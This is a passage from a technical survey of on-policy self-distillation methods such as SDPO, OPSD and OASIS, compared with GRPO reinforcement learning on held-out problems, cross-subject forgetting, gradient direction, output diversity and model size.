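This stage raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the mathematics teacher's 93.9. The student's LiveCodeBench score rose from 77.5 to 83.2, compared with 82.6 for the best teacher. The student beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. It did worse on the other four, including BrowseComp, a test of web search, where it scored 45.4 and the best teacher scored 51.7.

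The reward could explain how a student outperforms its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, says MiMo-V2.5 keeps the reward term to free the student from the limits of any single teacher. But most of MiMo-V2-Flash's leads over its teachers are under one point, and the benchmark comparison doesn't separate the reward's contribution from the teachers'.

Other developers report different arrangements. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes distillation from several teachers as a separate stage after reinforcement learning. Some of its rollouts start from part of a teacher's attempt, much as PrefixRL starts from part of a stored solution. *Micius-Flash* (2026) gives a distillation loss with four specialised teachers and no reward term. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and compared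 probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In these designs, the reward can still influence the student indirectly if reinforcement learning produced the teachers.

The teachers in these reports are mostly specialists whose advantage comes from extra training rather than from a reference solution in the prompt, so their success is weak evidence for adding an informed teacher's loss to the reward. *MOPD* (2026), which examines MiMo's method on a smaller model, also found that a stronger model can be a worse teacher if its predictions differ too much from the student's. Replacing the specialist mathematics teacher with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B lowered the student's AIME 2025 score from 51.5 to 45.6. When the loss was computed over only the most likely tokens, the same replacement lowered the score from 51.8 to 0.9.

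## Whether the gains hold on new problems and in longer training

A teacher can raise a student's score on the training problems without making it better at others, and an early lead can disappear as training continues. SDPO's result on programming doesn't rule out either possibility, because the model was trained for about 80 steps and then evaluated with new tests on the same problems. Adhinarta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for 200 steps, with separate problems for training and evaluation.

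### New tests and new problems

They split the LiveCodeBench v6 problems in half and trained on only one half. As in the original experiment, they held back some of each training problem's tests, and they used these to score the training problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four random seeds.

| Model | Method | Training problems, step 80 | New problems, step 80 | New problems, change over 200 steps |
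|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 41.2 | 33.3 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | SDPO | 44.1 | 30.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 41.8 | 36.4 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | SDPO | 43.0 | 33.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 36.2 | 32.7 | +2.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | SDPO | 48.5 | 25.2 | −9.9 |

At step 80, SDPO leads on the training problems but trails on new ones with all three models, so the original result and the re-test are compatible. All of a problem's tests check the same specification, so a program that passes the tests used in training is usually correct and passes the held-back tests too. After 200 steps, SDPO's gains on the held-back tests were 76 to 91 per cent as large as its gains on the tests used in training. This shows that the student had learned to solve those problems, but not whether it had learned anything it could use on others.

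SDPO's teacher makes this kind of learning likely because its prompt often contains a working program for the problem the student is attempting. The training set was also small. If Adhinarta and colleagues split the same 131 problems that Hübotter and colleagues used, a run of 200 steps with 32 problems each would go through the training half almost a hundred times, compared with about twenty times through the full set in the original run. The re-test therefore gave SDPO more opportunity to memorise, and a larger set might have produced a smaller decline. But GRPO trained on the same small set and still improved on new problems.

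The re-test doesn't undermine SDPO's results on the nine very hard programming problems, because the aim there was to solve each problem, whether or not the model got better at others.

### The lead after more steps

SDPO's lead on the training problems didn't last with the Qwen3 models either. GRPO improved more slowly but kept improving, and it overtook SDPO after about 160 steps. By step 200, GRPO solved 46.2 per cent of the training problems on held-back tests with the 8B model, compared with SDPO's 44.0. With the 14B model, the scores were 49.2 and 45.4. With Olmo, however, SDPO still led on the training problems at step 200, but its score on new problems had by then fallen to 21.0 per cent, 13.1 points below GRPO's.

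Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on single subjects. At first, the model learned biology, chemistry and physics faster with SDPO than with GRPO. After 200 steps, it averaged 66.1 per cent with SDPO and 67.0 per cent with GRPO on the subject it had trained on, up from 49.6 per cent before training. SDPO kept a clear lead only in chemistry.

### Training on one subject and testing on the others

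They also tested each of these models on the four subjects it hadn't trained on. The last two columns show the average change in accuracy across those four subjects.

| Trained on | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other areas | GRPO, other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
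| Physics | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Training with SDPO on any of the sciences lowered performance elsewhere. After training on biology, the model's score in materials science fell from 59.0 to 32.6 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. After training on physics, its tool-use score fell from 57.9 to 12.5, though the result varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Training on tool use reversed the pattern, though both changes were small. On tool use itself, SDPO finished below the untrained model's 57.9.

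These runs don't show that the teacher alone caused the lost accuracy. SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, and the larger steps could account for some of the loss. The rates differed because SDPO's original settings used the higher one and GRPO was unstable at it. Kim and colleagues found that lowering SDPO's learning rate delayed its decline but didn't prevent it, though they were training on mathematics with a frozen teacher.

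In a separate comparison in *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO can also help in areas the model wasn't trained on. Training on science with SDPO and a frozen teacher raised the model's AIME score from 32.7 to 55.6, while GRPO raised it only to 35.0. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 46.7 to 51.9 with SDPO and fell slightly with GRPO. Science questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much contest mathematics, so the gain probably reflects a change in how the model writes its answers, as with OPSD's transfer of thinking behaviour.

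On GPQA, however, SDPO lowered the score whichever area it trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how far the test problems are from the training problems, which they measured using a model that represents each problem as a list of numbers. Scores mostly improved on sets close to the training data and on very distant ones, and fell most on sets in between. They think training changes the model's behaviour on moderately similar problems in ways that don't suit those problems. Their results fit this explanation, but they inferred the pattern from a modest number of benchmarks and didn't vary the distance directly.

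### A teacher that moves and a sequence of subjects

How quickly the teacher follows the student also affects how much SDPO loses. In Adhinarta and colleagues' science runs, the teacher moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at every step. Wang and colleagues tried the same rate while training on mathematics, and the model's average over five benchmarks fell from 67.4 before training to 65.3. With a frozen teacher, the average rose to 71.9.

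They then updated the teacher only every ten steps, moving it 40 per cent of the way towards the student each time. The total movement is about the same, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, but the student has a fixed target between updates. The average was 71.8. Replacing the teacher with a full copy of the student every ten steps did slightly better, at 72.9. The fast teacher's constant movement was therefore more of a problem than its resemblance to the student, because it lets errors pass back and forth between the two. A slower teacher might also have reduced the losses in the single-subject experiment, where the GPQA score after science training fell by 5.6 points with the 5 per cent teacher but by only 1.3 with the frozen one.

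A frozen teacher didn't prevent SDPO's scores from falling when training covered several areas in turn. Wang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, then science, tool use and coding. SDPO was ahead early, scoring 56.4 per cent in mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO, and 65.7 in science after the second, compared with 56.4. After all four stages, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 and its tool-use score was 9.9, compared with 48.9 for the untrained model. With the 5 per cent teacher, scores fell to near zero after the third stage and stayed there. GRPO made smaller gains at each stage but finished above the untrained model in every category.

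### Comparing the direction of the updates

Accuracy after 200 steps shows where a model ended up but not when it began to go wrong. Adhinarta and colleagues therefore also examined the first update. Let g be the direction in which a method would move the parameters, and let ∇J be the direction in which expected reward on new problems rises fastest. For a small step of size η,

change in reward on new problems ≈ η × (∇J · g)

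The dot product of the two directions has the same sign as the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees. With a cosine of −0.16, a small step lowers J by 16 per cent of the amount that a step of the same length along ∇J would raise it.

They estimated ∇J with GRPO's gradient on problems outside the training set. For mathematics, these were the AIME and HMMT questions, which the model answered with thinking off. They then computed each method's gradient on its usual training problems without changing the model.

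| Training data and model | GRPO | OPSD or SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | +0.118 | −0.172 to −0.157 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-14B | +0.166 | −0.093 to −0.067 |
| Mathematics, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.026 | +0.051 to +0.062 |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
| Code, Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| Code, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +0.062 |

The ranges for mathematics cover six versions of OPSD. The teacher's thinking was either on or off, and its prompt contained the right solution, another problem's solution or no solution. Across four sizes of Qwen3, all 24 cosines were negative. At 8B, the cosine hardly depended on which solution, if any, was in the teacher's prompt. GRPO's cosine was positive at every size, but clearly so only at 8B and 14B.

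These cosines look small partly because GRPO's gradient is very noisy. Adhinarta and colleagues measured noise as the variance between seeds divided by the squared length of the average gradient. This ratio is 0 when every seed gives the same gradient. It is about 4 when four seeds give unrelated gradients of equal length, because their average has a quarter of each one's squared length. The ratio was at most 0.05 for OPSD and SDPO, and between 1.97 and 4.11 for GRPO.

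The estimate of ∇J for mathematics on Qwen3-8B scored 3.67. By a rough calculation, only 1 − 3.67/4, or about 8 per cent, of its squared length was repeatable. A noiseless method that followed the true gradient exactly would therefore have a measured cosine of only √0.08, or about 0.29. OPSD's cosine of −0.16 is more than half that size in the opposite direction, which is a substantial disagreement. For Olmo, the estimate scored 4.03, which leaves no detectable signal to compare with. OPSD's cosines on Olmo are small and positive, with error bars about as large as the values, so they are not evidence in its favour.

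Teacher guidance does deliver the steady signal that its supporters promise, but a steady signal can still point in the wrong direction. Sampling more rollouts makes GRPO's gradient more accurate, whereas for OPSD it only gives a more precise estimate of the same direction. The result also counts against the idea that an informed copy behaves like the ideal teacher described earlier, whose updates would follow the reward. The choice of training problems can't explain the difference, because GRPO trained on the same problems and its gradient pointed the right way.

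The test is a much weaker guide to the result of a full training run. With a thinking teacher, OPSD greatly improved Qwen3-8B's scores with thinking off, even though its first update had a cosine of −0.16. Supervised fine-tuning improved them even more, with a first-update cosine of −0.075. A student that has only begun to write long reasoning may do worse until it can finish that reasoning, so a useful change in behaviour could start with a harmful update. Conversely, SDPO's cosine for code on Olmo was slightly positive, but the model lost 9.9 points on new problems.

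The measured direction also differs from the direction of the updates in a real run. The OPSD runs trained a small set of added parameters, while the measurement used all of the model's parameters. In a real run, the optimiser also rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. A negative cosine suggests a problem with the signal at the starting model, but the tests on new problems are better evidence of the signal's eventual effect.

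### Fewer different solutions

A model can keep its average accuracy while losing some of its ways of solving a problem. Adhinarta and colleagues counted structurally different programs among eight attempts at each training problem and found fewer after SDPO than after GRPO. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, measured the effect with pass@k. They trained on four science subjects with SDPO's setup, which gives the teacher one of the student's own correct rollouts. They also tried a version that averages the losses from three teachers, each given a different correct rollout. The table gives averages over the four subjects and three seeds.

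| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | One teacher | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Three teachers | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | One teacher | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Three teachers | 68.7 | 75.3 |

With Qwen, GRPO scored 71.9 on pass@1 and 83.6 on pass@16, while three-teacher self-distillation scored 73.4 and 78.5. Robert and Qader describe these differences between methods as a rise and a fall, which reads like a change during training. The small pass@1 differences with Qwen are within the variation between seeds, but the pass@16 gaps are larger than that variation. The most extreme case is biology with Olmo, where self-distillation with a single teacher scored 53.4 on pass@1 and only 56.4 on pass@16, while GRPO scored 50.2 and 80.9.

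Nicolicioiu and colleagues trace the loss to the choice of demonstration. Suppose a student factors 75 per cent of the time and expands 25 per cent, and both methods always work. A correct rollout drawn at random will show factoring three times out of four. Suppose the teacher starts from the student's odds of 3 to 1 in favour of factoring and multiplies the odds of the demonstrated method by 9. The odds become 27 to 1 in favour of factoring after a factoring solution, and 3 to 1 in favour of expanding after an expanding solution.

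Under the reverse KL, the best student averages the logarithms of these odds, weighted by how often each demonstration appears:

0.75 × log 27 + 0.25 × log(1/3) = log 9

The student now factors 90 per cent of the time. If the teacher is then updated to match the student's new preferences, the next round gives odds of 52 to 1, or 98 per cent. Both solution methods earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would have kept the original odds of 3 to 1. In practice GRPO also narrows a model's range of solutions, although its objective does not favour this narrowing.

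Their theorem covers the reverse KL with a frozen teacher. OPSD uses the forward KL, which averages probabilities instead of their logarithms and in this example would raise factoring only from 75 to 79 per cent. So the narrowing should be slower under OPSD, although Nicolicioiu and colleagues didn't test that.

One experiment tested whether variety matters for harder problems by having Qwen3-1.7B find a path through a small graph. Each training graph had short and long routes to the target. Self-distillation did well on similar graphs, and on larger ones it had the best pass@1 of the methods tested. But it failed completely on graphs that required a wider range of routes. Giving the teacher varied demonstrations from other models didn't help, and the students still explored few routes.

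Monitoring entropy per token, the usual way to track variety during training, might not reveal this problem. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy per token than the models trained with GRPO, meaning they were less certain about each word. But they varied the wording more than the approach, and they solved fewer problems in sixteen attempts.

### Evidence from larger models

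In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, but the models were tested on the same problems they were trained on. The re-test on new problems covers only two sizes of Qwen3, and SDPO lost to GRPO by a similar margin at both.

By contrast, Hossain and colleagues report that OPSD's gains shrink as the student gets larger and nearly vanish by 8B. They argue that a larger student has less to learn from the solution. The solution's wording accounted for 29.6 per cent of the divergence between teacher and student at 1.7B and 17.3 per cent at 4B. At 1.7B, the switch to thinking mode accounted for 55 per cent.

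Their remedy, OASIS, uses the verifier to choose which of the student's attempts the teacher scores. The student makes eight attempts at a problem, and OASIS applies OPSD's loss to the shortest correct one. The teacher's prompt contains another attempt at the same problem, usually one that failed, so the method needs only final answers, not written solutions. The table shows gains over the untrained model in avg@12, averaged across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

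| Model | OPSD, 100 steps | OPSD, longer run | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.1 | – | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.0 | +3.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +2.2 | +3.2 |

The second column supports the claim that OPSD stops working as models grow, but the third makes that claim much weaker. In the longer runs, which used twice as many problems per step for up to 200 steps, OPSD recovered most of the missing gain. The 4B and 8B results are from single training runs, and a one-point lead at 8B could be chance. OASIS also generates far more text than OPSD. At 1.7B, it produced 43.5 million tokens in 100 steps, compared with 2.8 million for OPSD.

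These scores are for models with thinking on. With thinking off, Adhinarta and colleagues found that OPSD improved the 14B model far more than the 1.7B model. The apparent effect of size therefore depends on whether thinking is on, and neither set of results shows that larger models learn more from the solution.

### Methods that keep the reward

The re-tests by Adhinarta and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues cover SDPO and OPSD, in which the teacher sets the direction of every update. Adhinarta and colleagues deliberately left out methods that keep GRPO and use the teacher only to adjust it, so their results can't be used to judge RLSD or CEPO.

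OASIS is a partial exception, because the reward determines where its teacher applies, and it was tested on contest questions that were not in the training data. But Hossain and colleagues didn't test it outside mathematics. LUFFY's scores held up outside mathematics, but it has no informed teacher.

Loss of variety also seems avoidable when the reward has a larger role. SC-GRPO scored higher than GRPO on pass@8, and so did HDPO when its distillation loss had the larger of the two weights. The results from long runs are less reassuring. In Jiang and colleagues' 500-step experiments, training on the plain sum of the two losses collapsed on some datasets, though GRPO alone also collapsed on some of them.

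The results described so far for informed teachers above 14B all come from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and GRPO alone did better in both comparisons. It beat ordinary self-distillation by a wide margin in Shen, Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the teacher had a confusing prompt, and RLSD by a small margin in Cai and colleagues' re-test. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so these results are weak evidence of how an informed teacher would affect a much larger system.
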